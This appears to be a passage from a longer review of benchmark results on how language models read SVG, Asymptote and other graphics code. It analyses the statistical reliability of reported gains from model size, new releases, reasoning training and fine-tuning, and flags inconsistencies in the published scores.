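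A limit on output length can lower scores even more. *Vector-Bench* (Gupta and Hebbar, 2026) tested models on editing SVG code. Every output from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 85% of those from GPT-5, hit the limit before it was complete. GPT-5 fully solved 2.5% of the tasks and Gemini solved none. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's lighter tier, always finished and scored 54.0 for partial progress, compared with 9.1 for GPT-5. Models that reason at length often use much of their output allowance before they start on the answer, so a limit that was generous for an older model can be too low for a newer one.

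### Geometry problems with drawing code

Most SGP-Bench questions are about things a viewer can see at a glance. *GeoGramBench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, which is to reconstruct a figure from its code and then solve a mathematical problem about it. Each of the 500 problems has a short text and a drawing program, usually in Asymptote, a language for technical figures. The answer is a number, such as a length, an angle or a volume, so the scores need no correction for chance.

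Luo and colleagues started with about 905,000 problems from three open collections. Roughly 1% contained Asymptote drawings. After automatic filtering, four experts with master's degrees or higher checked the remaining problems, reworded many, and changed coordinates that gave away the answer. This left 392 problems. The team added 108 from other tests, including 61 that involve mostly solid geometry and needed new drawing code.

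The team then sorted the problems by the complexity of the figure. The 102 problems at the easiest level have one or two basic shapes. The 279 at the middle level require the solver to combine several parts of a flat figure. The 119 at the hardest level involve features such as solid objects, folding, projection or repeated constructions. A problem with a complicated figure can need little mathematics, and one with a simple figure can need a lot. On an existing mathematics test, Luo and colleagues found that one model's accuracy on problems with drawing code depended mostly on the figure's complexity and hardly at all on the official difficulty rating.

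Each model answered every problem eight times, and its score is the average over all the answers. These are the results for five OpenAI models, in percent:

| Model | Overall | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 |
| o1-preview | 53.2 | 74.0 | 55.9 | 25.3 |
| o1 | 70.9 | 85.9 | 76.1 | 44.7 |
| o3-mini | 70.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 42.7 |
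| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 90.4 | 84.6 | 39.3 |

o1 scored 49.5 points higher than GPT-4o, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. The o1 models were OpenAI's first trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. That training is an obvious possible cause of the improvement, although OpenAI changed other things as well.

From o1 to GPT-5, the overall score rises by 4.1 points. If each problem counts as one independent observation, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The 8.5-point gain at the middle level exceeds its margin of 6.6, but the 4.5-point gain at the easiest level is within its margin of 8.8.

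### Did GPT-5 get worse at the hardest problems?

GPT-5 scored 5.4 points below o1 at the hardest level. With 119 problems, the difference has a standard error of about 6.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 12.5 points. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because averaging eight answers removes some of the randomness in each model's output and, if both models answered the same problems, variation in difficulty would partly cancel out. But the standard error would have to be below about 2.8 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

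The two models also appear not to have answered the same set of problems. The easiest level has 25 problems about length, with eight answers to each, so any score on those 200 answers must be a multiple of 0.5%. GPT-5's 87.5% fits, but o1's 88.39% does not. o1's score matches 198 correct answers out of 224, which would mean 28 problems. All five of o1's scores by problem type at this level fit a total of 119 problems, while GPT-5's fit the published total of 102. Luo and colleagues may have revised the test, or moved problems between levels, after they ran o1.

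GPT-5's figures for the hardest level are also inconsistent. Weighting its scores on the six types of problem by their published counts gives an average of 42.1%, not 39.3%. If 42.1% is correct, the fall is only 2.6 points.

On hard problems, GPT-5 scored much lower than o1 on areas (19.3% against 35.3%) and volumes (21.8% against 36.2%), but higher on angles, lengths and counts. Areas and volumes make up 73 of the 119 problems, and the combined difference of about 15 points slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 14. This is weak evidence, because searching six types for the largest fall is likely to turn up one that seems too large for chance.

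GPT-5's scores could also depend on how much reasoning it did, which users can set. Luo and colleagues report the prompt and the sampling temperature (0.6) but no reasoning setting. Less reasoning would probably lower scores most on problems with many steps. On these data, GPT-5 does better than o1 on figures of medium complexity, but there is no good evidence that it does better or worse on the hardest ones.

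### New questions in 2026

The highest recent scores come from a different set of questions, in *Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, April 2026). Two of its 49 design tasks ask multiple-choice questions about SVG files and give the model only the code. The 300 files come from a collection of commercial design templates. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw each rendered picture and wrote two four-option questions about it, one perceptual and one semantic, as in *SVGenius*.

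GPT-5.4 answered 84.7% of the perceptual questions and 93.7% of the semantic ones correctly. Gemini 3.1 scored 87.0% and 90.0%, but Deganutti and colleagues chose between two versions of Gemini for each task and reported the results under one name. With 300 questions of each kind, the margin of error on the difference between the models is about 5.6 points for perceptual questions and 4.4 for semantic ones. Both differences are within these margins, so the results do not show which model is better.

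Deganutti and colleagues conclude that visible properties are harder to infer from code than meaning is. GPT-5.4's 9-point difference between the two kinds of question supports this, but Gemini's 3-point difference is too small to be reliable.

### Why the new scores can't be subtracted from the old ones

GPT-4o scored 63.3% on SGP-Bench, and GPT-5.4 scored 93.7% on a different set of questions. The apparent gain of 30 points therefore reflects differences between the questions as well as between the models. In GPT-5.4's test, the drawings came from other sources, another model wrote the questions, and the mix of topics was different.

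The two sets of questions seem to differ a lot. On SGP-Bench, GPT-5 scored 91.7% on colour but only 67.8% on what the drawing represents. On the 2026 questions, GPT-5.4 scored higher on meaning than on visible properties. It is much more likely that the newer semantic questions are easier than that OpenAI's models reversed their strengths within a few releases.

Deganutti and colleagues did not test any 2024 models, so the gain since then on their semantic questions is unknown. It would be under 4 points if GPT-4o had scored 90%, and over 30 points if it had scored 60%.

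A proper comparison would use the same files, questions, prompt and rules for reading answers for both models. It would also allow each model enough output tokens to finish, and record how much reasoning it used. Researchers could run an old model on the new questions or a new model on the old ones, but the first is impossible once a developer withdraws an old closed model.

With results for each question, they could also measure the gain more precisely. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that only the newer model got right, and c the number that only the older one got right. Then

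gain = (b - c) / n

SE = sqrt(b + c - (b - c)^2 / n) / n

Suppose the older model gets 240 of 300 questions right and the newer one gets 264, including 36 that only the newer model gets right (b), while 12 are right only for the older one (c). The gain is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If the models had earned the same scores on separate sets of 300 questions, the margin would have been about 5.8 points, even with sets of equal average difficulty.

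*VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison on a related task. The researchers gave older and newer models the code of the same 300 SVG files, drawn from public code on GitHub, and asked for a written description of each picture. The files are fairly long, with a target length of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-5 graded each description against one by a human, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 46.0 and GPT-5.1 scored 62.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 45.8 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4, but Flash is Google's lighter line, so that gain probably reflects size as well as generation.

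The size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, the grade given by GPT-5 rose by 16.2 points, a measure of similarity in meaning rose by 3.6, and a measure of shared wording rose only from 21.3 to 21.5. The wording measure is a poor measure of understanding because it can give a low score to a correct description that uses different words. GPT-5's grades might favour text from closely related models, but it gave the top score to Google's model, which suggests that any such bias is not overwhelming.

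### The best published scores

The table gives the highest published scores on these tests. For *SVGenius*, it covers only the models in the main results.

| Test | Best score (%) | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGP-Bench, SVG | 77.5 | GPT-5 | *InternVL3.5* |
| SGP-Bench, CAD | 74.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qiu and colleagues |
| SVGenius, hard perceptual | 44.4 | DeepSeek-R1 | *SVGenius* |
| SVGenius, hard semantic | 71.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *SVGenius* |
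| GeoGramBench, overall | 75.0 | GPT-5 | Luo and colleagues |
| GeoGramBench, hardest level | 49.1 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Luo and colleagues |
| Graphic-Design-Bench, perceptual | 87.0 | Gemini 3.1 | Deganutti and colleagues |
| Graphic-Design-Bench, semantic | 93.7 | GPT-5.4 | Deganutti and colleagues |

Only the last two rows cover models from 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. There seem to be no published results for the newest models on SGP-Bench or *SVGenius*, so the older rows probably understate what current models can do. The CAD score is particularly dated because it comes from the original 2024 run.

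The best open model in the SGP-Bench rerun, InternVL3.5 with 241 billion parameters, scored 70.7% on the SVG questions. That is 12.7 points above the best open model in the original results, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. On the hard perceptual questions in *SVGenius*, DeepSeek-R1 answered only one more of the 45 questions correctly than GPT-4o.

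## Do other narrow structured tests show the same trends?

Larger models in a family usually score higher on other structured tests too, but the gain varies widely. Results for successive releases are less consistent. The score rose by 28 points between two OpenAI models on a test of reading pictures from grids of digits, but OpenAI's newer models scored well below an older one on a test of abstract rules.

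Five tests from 2025 and 2026 allow a comparison with graphics code. Three give the model only text, as SGP-Bench does. One uses pictures, and one uses both.

### Visual puzzles and model size

*SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025) uses software to generate visual puzzles, each with a single correct answer. The model sees a picture instead of code. The 25 kinds of puzzle include counting the cells that differ between two coloured boards, sorting the slices of a pie chart by size, and predicting the next panel in a sequence of rotated shapes. The test has 2,500 questions, 100 of each kind. People averaged 75.8%, and GPT-5, the best model, scored 51.1%.

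The table shows the open model families that Alam and colleagues tested at more than one size, using the same measure of gain as for SGP-Bench.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3, 7, 32 | 20.2, 24.7, 32.2 | 11.7 |
| InternVL3 | 8, 38 | 24.0, 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4, 8, 30, 235 | 29.4, 31.1, 31.8, 41.3 | 6.7 |
| Molmo2 | 4, 8 | 22.2, 19.6 | -8.6 |

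Qwen2.5-VL improves at an almost constant rate, gaining 12.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters over the first step up in model size and 11.4 over the next. Both rates are close to the median of about 11 on SGP-Bench's SVG questions. The two InternVL3 models were tested on both the puzzles and the SVG questions. They gained 12.6 points per tenfold increase on the SVG questions and less on the puzzles, but both rates have margins of error above 3 points, so the true rates could be the same.

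Qwen3-VL gains only 2.4 points from 4 to 30 billion parameters, which is just within the margin of error, and 9.5 points from 30 to 235 billion. The two largest models are mixtures of experts, and the 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. By that count it is the smallest of the four, so it's not surprising that it scores about the same as the 8-billion model. From 30 to 235 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 66.8% on geometry puzzles but only from 26.4% to 29.2% on counting puzzles, which is within the margin of error.

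In the Molmo2 family, the larger model scored 2.6 points lower overall, just over the 2.3-point margin of error. Geometry puzzles account for the whole drop. Accuracy on them fell from 30.6% to 17.8%, too large a difference to plausibly be chance, though the scores don't show what caused it.

### An unfamiliar programming language

*SwiftEval* (Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova, 2025) compares the effect of model size on a new test and a familiar one. The new test has 28 problems in Swift, Apple's programming language, which an experienced engineer wrote by hand. One problem is to write a function that compares version numbers, and another is to write a cache with a maximum capacity. Each of 44 models wrote 20 programs per problem, and its score is the share of those programs that passed automatic checks. The familiar test is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that researchers have used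 since 2021.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | HumanEval, Python (%) | SwiftEval, Swift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct | 7, 14, 32 | 88.4, 89.6, 92.7 | 40.0, 62.8, 79.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder Instruct | 1.3, 6.7, 33 | 65.2, 78.6, 79.3 | 10.8, 17.5, 32.0 |
| Granite Code Instruct | 3, 8, 20, 34 | 51.2, 57.9, 60.4, 62.2 | 12.1, 23.1, 17.6, 32.1 |

From 7 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 Coder gained 39.1 points on Swift and only 4.3 on Python. Part of the contrast arises because a model at 88% has little room to improve. One way to allow for this is to compare log-odds:

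log-odds = ln(p / (1 - p))

where p is the share of correct answers. An increase of 1 takes a model from 50% to 73%, or from 88% to 95%. Qwen2.5 Coder's log-odds rose by 0.5 on Python and by 1.7 on Swift, so the lack of room explains only part of the difference.

Petrukha and colleagues suspect that models have memorised some of HumanEval. They cite research that found 8% to 18% of it in two public collections of training text. Memorised answers would raise the scores of small models and so flatten the trend. They also report that, among open models below 70 billion parameters, size and score correlated at 0.50 on Swift and 0.30 on Python. The comparisons within families are more convincing, because the table includes only 37 such models, and with so few, a gap of 0.20 is about one standard error if the two correlations are independent.

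However, the published margins of error for Swift are too narrow. The margin for the smallest Qwen model in the table is 3.8 points, about what 560 independent answers would give. But those answers cover only 28 problems, an extreme case of the grouping problem in SGP-Bench. In the worst case, where a model always solves some problems and never solves the others, the margin would be about 18 points for one score and about 24 points for the difference between two scores. Qwen2.5 Coder's total gain exceeds 24 points, but the dip at 20 billion parameters in the Granite family does not.

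### A jump between two releases

The questions about pictures in *PixelBench* are closer to SGP-Bench. The model gets a list of two to eight colours and a grid of digits, and each digit gives the colour of one dot. It then has to choose what the picture shows from ten options. This small grid, with 0 for white and 1 for red, draws a heart:

```
01100110
11111111
11111111
01111110
00111100
00011000
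```

The grids in the test measure 16, 32 or 64 dots on each side, so the largest contain 4,096 digits. The difficulty is seeing how digits on different lines fit together. Unlike an SVG file, a grid has no named shapes, curves or hidden objects.

GPT-6 Astra answered 67.5% of the 600 questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.2%. Claude Opus 5 scored 35.3%, Kimi K3 27.3%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 21.8% and Seed-2.1 Pro 16.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 12.5%, only about two standard errors above the 10% expected by chance.

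The 28.3-point jump from Sol to Astra is far too large to be luck. The 600 questions appear to use 100 photographs, each turned into a grid in six ways, so the results are not independent. The margin of error for the difference would be 5.4 points if the results were independent, and about 13 points if all six versions of a photograph always gave the same result.

The gain also doesn't depend on how the grids were made. GPT-6 Astra drew half of them, which could have given it an advantage, and a fixed algorithm drew the rest. On the algorithm's grids alone, the score still rose from 32.3% to 57.3%. Every model did better on Astra's grids, and Claude Opus 5 benefited slightly more than Astra did.

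Astra's lead over Sol was larger on detailed pictures. On the algorithm's smallest grids, Sol scored 34% and Astra 48%, a lead of 14 points. On the largest, Sol again scored 34% and Astra 67%, a lead of 33 points. Astra apparently used the extra detail, while Sol did not. With only 100 questions per grid size, the difference between the two leads is about equal to its margin of error.

The cause of the jump is harder to identify. OpenAI later released both a GPT-6.2 Astra and a GPT-6.2 Sol, so Astra and Sol are separate lines, and the models may differ in size as well as generation. *PixelBench* lists the reasoning settings for its drawing tasks but not for these questions.

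### What a jump means for forecasts

Two scores cannot show whether a jump is part of a trend. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer series of scores that includes the same two models. The test has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or reordering the letters of a word. The prompts form 136 groups, each with four versions of the same problem. Each model answered every prompt six times.

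For each model, the table gives the share of correct answers and the estimated chance that 16 answers in a row are correct, four for each version of a problem.

| Model | Single answers (%) | All 16 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |

A straight line through the stricter scores of the first two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predicts 56.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 83.4%. A line from GPT-5.6 Sol through GPT-6 Astra predicts an impossible 112.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, in a panel that included GPT-5.5. This selection probably lowers GPT-5.5's score a little and makes the first step look larger than it is, so it can't explain the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

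The size of the jump also depends on the measure. From Sol to Astra, the share of single correct answers rose by 9.6 points and the stricter score by 29.2, although both were calculated from the same answers. In log-odds, the share of single correct answers rose by 1.5, and the *PixelBench* score, corrected for chance, rose by 1.3. The two tests therefore show a fairly similar improvement. Their raw gains of 10 and 28 points look very different because the same change in log-odds adds more points in the middle of the scale than near the top.

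For the same reason, DeepSeek V4 Pro could improve just as much in log-odds but gain only about 6 percentage points, from 12.5% to roughly 19%. A model whose score has barely moved from chance may therefore have made real progress.

These results are consistent with a wide range of scores for the next model on *PixelBench*. Another gain of 28 points would take it to 96%, and another rise of 1.3 in log-odds would take it to 88%. A rise as small as the one from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on the easy prompts would take it to only 75%. The same uncertainty applies to SGP-Bench. Nobody could have predicted from earlier models how well GPT-6 would read graphics code.

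### Newer models that score lower

*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. In one task, "CAT" becomes "LiHCa" and "HELLO" becomes "OBMgMgP". The rule replaces each letter with the symbol of the chemical element whose atomic number matches the letter's place in the alphabet, so "BACK" becomes "HeHLiNa". Other rules rearrange symbols in a row, a grid or a cube.

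Language models wrote each rule as a program, along with a second program to undo it. The researchers kept a rule only if running both programs restored the original input. This catches many faulty rules but does not ensure that the examples are enough to identify the rule. They relied on GPT-5 mini to judge that. People solved 68.5% of a set of 108 tasks, so most were solvable.

OpenAI's models came out of order on the same number of basic tasks. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

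| Model | Correct out of 108 | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41 | 38.0 | 3,175 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36 | 33.3 | 2,132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 23.1 | 989 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 17.6 | 993 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 | 11.1 | 935 |

GPT-5.2 scored 20.4 points below GPT-5, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A third of the tasks seem to be copies of others with the symbols changed, which could widen the margin to 15 points, still less than the drop. GPT-5.4 scored 14.8 points below GPT-5, a drop that is a little less certain. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 is better at these tasks, since their scores differ by only six tasks. Elsewhere, Ma and colleagues report 21.3% for GPT-5.2 on what appear to be the same 108 tasks, four more correct answers than in this table.

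The full test has 1,054 items based on 72 rules. GPT-5 scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.2 scored 28.3%. Much of that gap comes from rules that need outside knowledge, such as the chemical elements, where GPT-5 scored 52.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 23.9%. When the researchers replaced the symbols in the rearrangement tasks with others (a in place of 0, for example), GPT-5.2 scored 28.5% and GPT-5 scored 23.6%. The older model therefore did not score higher on everything, though this last difference is within the margin of error.

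Some very low scores on this test reflect breakdowns in reasoning or format. Qwen3 scored 0.0% with 8 billion parameters, 14.2% with 14 billion and 19.3% with 32 billion, but Ma and colleagues classed all of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses as such breakdowns. Only the gain from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters is therefore much evidence of a difference in ability.

### What token use can explain

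GPT-5 used about three times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. The difference in reasoning tokens may be larger, because a total usually includes the prompt. If the prompt and the visible answer took 600 tokens, for example, GPT-5 would have used about 2,600 for reasoning and GPT-5.4 about 390.

Shorter reasoning is therefore a plausible reason for the newer models' lower scores. The researchers list the temperature for each kind of task but no reasoning setting, and a lower default in the newer models would be enough to produce this gap. They also attribute the order of the models' scores more to reasoning budget and solution strategy than to a simple ranking of ability.

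Token use can't explain everything in the table. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini used similar numbers of tokens, yet GPT-5.4 solved 13 more tasks, a difference of 12 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 used almost the same number, so the 5.6-point difference between them must come from something else, possibly chance. A model may also stop early because it has settled on a wrong rule, in which case a larger token allowance would not help. Running GPT-5.4 with enough reasoning to match GPT-5's 3,175 tokens would test the token-use explanation directly.

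Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on their easy prompts at both low and high reasoning effort, and compared the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used an average of 29 reasoning tokens at low effort and 6,616 at high effort, and its score on mathematics and symbol manipulation rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. Such a large effect on a test of following rules in text makes it more plausible that shorter reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 20 points.

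On questions about what a picture shows, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, although it had plenty of room to improve. Across the 18 models, high effort added an average of 23 points in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only 4 in vision and 1.9 in counting objects in pictures. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 5.5's vision score rose from 5.4% to 26.1%, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen's fell from 62.1% to 47.9%.

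Visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by reading one failed response for each model and prompt, and a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share at 72%. A likely explanation is that a model can check a calculation by redoing it but cannot recover a detail it misread in the image.

Models read SVG code as text, so no information is lost in processing an image, but they still have to work out where the shapes lie. High reasoning effort added about 15 points on average on spatial and positional prompts, which mix text and pictures. Evidence from graphics tasks is needed to show how much longer reasoning would improve the reading of graphics code.

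### Steady rises, late jumps and reversals

The results follow three patterns. In a steady rise, the score improves with each larger or newer model. In a late jump, the score improves little at first, then makes most of its gain with one model. In a reversal, a larger or newer model scores lower by more than the margin of error.

| Shape | Clearest cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Qwen2.5-VL on SPHINX, Qwen2.5 Coder on SwiftEval | Qwen3 on A2RBench, because the smallest model's answers broke down |
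| Late jump | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's First Exam | Qwen3-VL on SPHINX, because the shape depends on how parameters are counted |
| Reversal | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 on A2RBench, Molmo2 on SPHINX geometry puzzles | Gemini 4 Neon above the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon on Humanity's First Exam, within the margin |

*PixelBench* alone is weak evidence of a late jump, because it includes only two OpenAI models. The longer series on the easy prompts makes a late jump more likely, since progress there was slow just before the same step.

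The clear steady rises all come from comparing model sizes within a family. The late jump and the largest reversal come from comparing releases, which can also differ in how long they reason by default. Five tests are too few to establish a rule, and the Molmo2 result is an exception.

Graphics code fits the same pattern. Scores rise mostly steadily with model size on SGP-Bench, and they jumped between releases on GeoGramBench. No drop between releases on graphics code is as well supported as the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, because GPT-5's apparent drop on GeoGramBench's hardest problems could be due to chance.

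## How much of the gain comes from size, and how much from training and reasoning?

Size and training both have large effects. On geometry problems with drawing code, a model 21 times as large as another scored 26 points higher after much the same training. Among models with 32 billion parameters, differences in training alone produced a similar gap. Training models to reason seems to help a good deal, but in one experiment, forcing such a model to reason for longer barely raised its score.

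### Why the gain from a new release has no exact breakdown

A new release can change a model's size, training data, training method and reasoning time at once, so the gap between the old and new scores doesn't show how much each change contributed. To isolate the effect of size, for example, researchers need models that differ only in size.

Even then, the gain may not divide into fixed shares for size and training. On SGP-Bench's SVG questions, InternVL3 scored 50.6% with 8 billion parameters and 59.1% with 38 billion, while InternVL3.5 scored 54.9% and 69.5% at the same sizes. The total gain from the smaller InternVL3 to the larger InternVL3.5 is 18.9 points. If the increase in size is counted first, size accounts for 8.5 points and the new release for 10.4. If the release is counted first, it accounts for 4.3 points and size for 14.6. Size's share is therefore 45% or 77%, depending on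 the order, because the new training helped the larger model more.

### Size and training on geometry problems

GeoGramBench, the set of 500 geometry problems with drawing code, allows both kinds of comparison. Luo and colleagues tested three of the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which means it retrained them on R1's solutions, using about 800,000 examples. They also tested other models of the same sizes with different training.

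| Model | Parameters (billions) | Further training | Overall (%) | Hardest level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen | 1.5 | R1's solutions | 36.7 | 11.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 | the same, then reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 15.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen | 7 | R1's solutions | 53.4 | 24.2 |
| Sky-T1-mini | 7 | the same, then reinforcement learning | 52.7 | 24.8 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 32 | about 17,000 worked solutions | 40.6 | 17.0 |
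| s1.1 | 32 | 1,000 worked solutions | 54.6 | 26.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen | 32 | R1's solutions | 62.7 | 35.9 |
| QwQ | 32 | reinforcement learning | 67.1 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | newer generation | 70.0 | 43.3 |

Across the three distilled models, scores rose by about 25 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 1.5 and 7 billion, and by 14 points per tenfold increase between 7 and 32 billion. These rates may be slightly too low, because the two smaller models had the advantage of starting from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, while the largest started from a general version.

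All the 32-billion-parameter models except Qwen3 descend from the Qwen2.5 generation. Their scores run from 40.6% to 67.1%, a range of 26.6 points. The distilled models, which have from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, have a range of 26.0 points. Both ranges depend on which models Luo and colleagues happened to include, so they don't show that size and training each explain half of all progress. But a 7-billion-parameter model with good training beat a 32-billion-parameter one with worse training by 12.8 points.

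The model s1.1 scored 14 points higher than Bespoke-Stratos despite learning from far fewer worked solutions, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the ranking. The difference could come from the choice of problems, the quality of the solutions or the length of the reasoning in them.

DeepScaleR offers a cleaner test because it is the distilled 1.5-billion model with one more stage of training. In this stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems and the training software reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. The model gained 7.1 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 6. Judging by the gap between the two smaller distilled models, nearly doubling the model's size would bring a similar gain. Some of the gain might come from familiar material, since DeepScaleR's training problems and GeoGramBench both draw on a collection called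 Omni-MATH, although Luo and colleagues altered many of the problems. A similar stage of training did not improve the 7-billion model, since Sky-T1-mini scored 0.7 points below the model it started from.

All these models had some training in reasoning. The closest comparison with a more ordinary model is between R1, which scored 69.2%, and DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same architecture and number of parameters and scored 62.1%. The gap is 12.6 points at the hardest level, but the two models seem to have answered different versions of the test. V3-0324's 66.35% on the easiest angle problems fits 26 problems with eight answers each, as o1's score does, while R1's 73.86% fits the 22 problems in the published version. The gap may also understate the effect of reasoning training, because V3-0324 came out two months after R1 and DeepSeek had improved V3's reasoning by then.

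### Forcing a model to reason for longer

Besides training a model to reason, researchers can give a trained model more time to reason. Luo and colleagues tested this with a technique called budget forcing. When s1.1 was about to finish its reasoning, the software added the word "Wait", which usually makes a model continue and check its work. They tested limits of one, two, four and six additions per problem.

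| Times "Wait" was added | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,544 | 54.6 |
| 1 | 11,336 | 54.9 |
| 2 | 12,319 | 54.9 |
| 4 | 15,245 | 54.9 |
| 6 | 18,710 | 54.4 |

Accuracy was 0.2 points lower with 77% more tokens. Luo and colleagues contrast this with AIME 2024, a mathematics competition on which the same technique had raised an earlier version of the model from 50.0% to 56.7%. But that test has only 30 problems, so the improvement is two more correct answers.

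The forced runs are less precise than they look. Luo and colleagues state that each score averages eight answers per problem, and the scores for the unforced run are consistent with this. But at each level of difficulty, the scores for the forced runs match whole numbers of problems, such as 78 out of 102, which would be unlikely with eight answers per problem. These runs probably used one answer per problem. If so, a real gain of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed, though a gain as large as the one from better training would have shown up.

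Luo and colleagues' explanation, based on reading the models' reasoning, is that the models often rechecked the code but rarely corrected a wrong idea of the figure. Extra time helps little if each check starts from the same mistake. The experiment also started at over 10,000 tokens per problem, so it can't show how a model would do with only 500. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy prompts, high reasoning effort added about 15 points on spatial questions, which suggests that the first few thousand tokens matter more.

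### Does reasoning training beat "pure scaling"?

*SVGenius* concludes that reasoning training does more than "pure scaling" to overcome models' limitations on SVG code. Its lead example compares the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 51.9% on easy semantic questions, with the ordinary 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored 50.5%. The 1.3-point difference is well within the margin of error of about 15 points. The two models also apparently answered different sets of questions, like the Qwen3 models on this test.

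The full results allow a better test. In this table, the last column combines the numbers of correct answers that the published percentages imply.

| Model | Perceptual: easy, medium, hard (%) | Semantic: easy, medium, hard (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.7, 38.5, 24.4 | 50.5, 47.4, 51.1 | 48.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 64.2, 43.4, 42.2 | 51.9, 52.6, 37.8 | 50.2 |
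| QwQ 32B | 62.4, 34.6, 33.3 | 53.8, 57.7, 37.8 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2, 55.1, 44.4 | 74.2, 71.8, 55.6 | 65.3 |

The two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models did about as well as an ordinary model more than twice their size, but size made little difference here. Qwen2.5 scored 41.9% overall with 3 billion parameters and gained only about 5 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model would have scored about 47%. The reasoning models scored 2 to 3 points above this, well within the margin of error of nearly 7 points.

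They also did no better at repairing broken SVG code. On hard drawings, the 72-billion-parameter model fixed 40.0% of the bugs, the distilled model 34.0%, and QwQ 10.4%.

DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger evidence that size isn't the only source of the gain. It scored 16.4 points above the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model overall, and about 24 points above it on both easy and medium semantic questions. Its lead on hard semantic questions was only 4.4 points, or two questions. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for any one token. Even if all 671 billion are counted, Qwen2.5's trend would predict a gain of only about 5 points from the extra size.

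Reasoning training is a likely reason for the rest, but R1 also comes from a different developer and was trained on different text. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, would remove most of these differences, but *SVGenius* does not include V3.

### Teaching a model with captions of rendered pictures

Training can also target graphics code directly. Qiu and colleagues did this with a method they call symbolic instruction tuning. They rendered 72,000 SVG files from a public collection of icons and asked an OpenAI model with vision to describe each picture in detail. Each description became the desired answer to a question about the code. A language model trained on these pairs sees only text, but the answers contain information from the pictures.

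They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on growing numbers of examples and retested it on SGP-Bench's SVG questions.

| Training examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7 |
| 10,000 | 48.0 |
| 25,000 | 50.3 |
| 40,000 | 51.2 |
| 55,000 | 51.4 |

The tuned models often gave correct answers in the wrong format, so Qiu and colleagues used another language model to extract the answers and rescored the original model in the same way. This changed the starting score from 46.5% in the main results to 46.7% here. The fair estimate of the gain is therefore 4.7 points, just above the worst-case margin of 4.2 points.

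The 70-billion version scored 57.4% without any such training. Tuning closed somewhat more than two-fifths of the gap, but the last 15,000 examples added only 0.2 points. Qiu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning cannot easily make up for differences in size. That may be true of this recipe, but one kind of training data on one small model is a narrow basis for a general rule. The test and training icons also came from the same collection, and the paper doesn't describe any step to keep the two sets apart, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same or very similar drawings during training.

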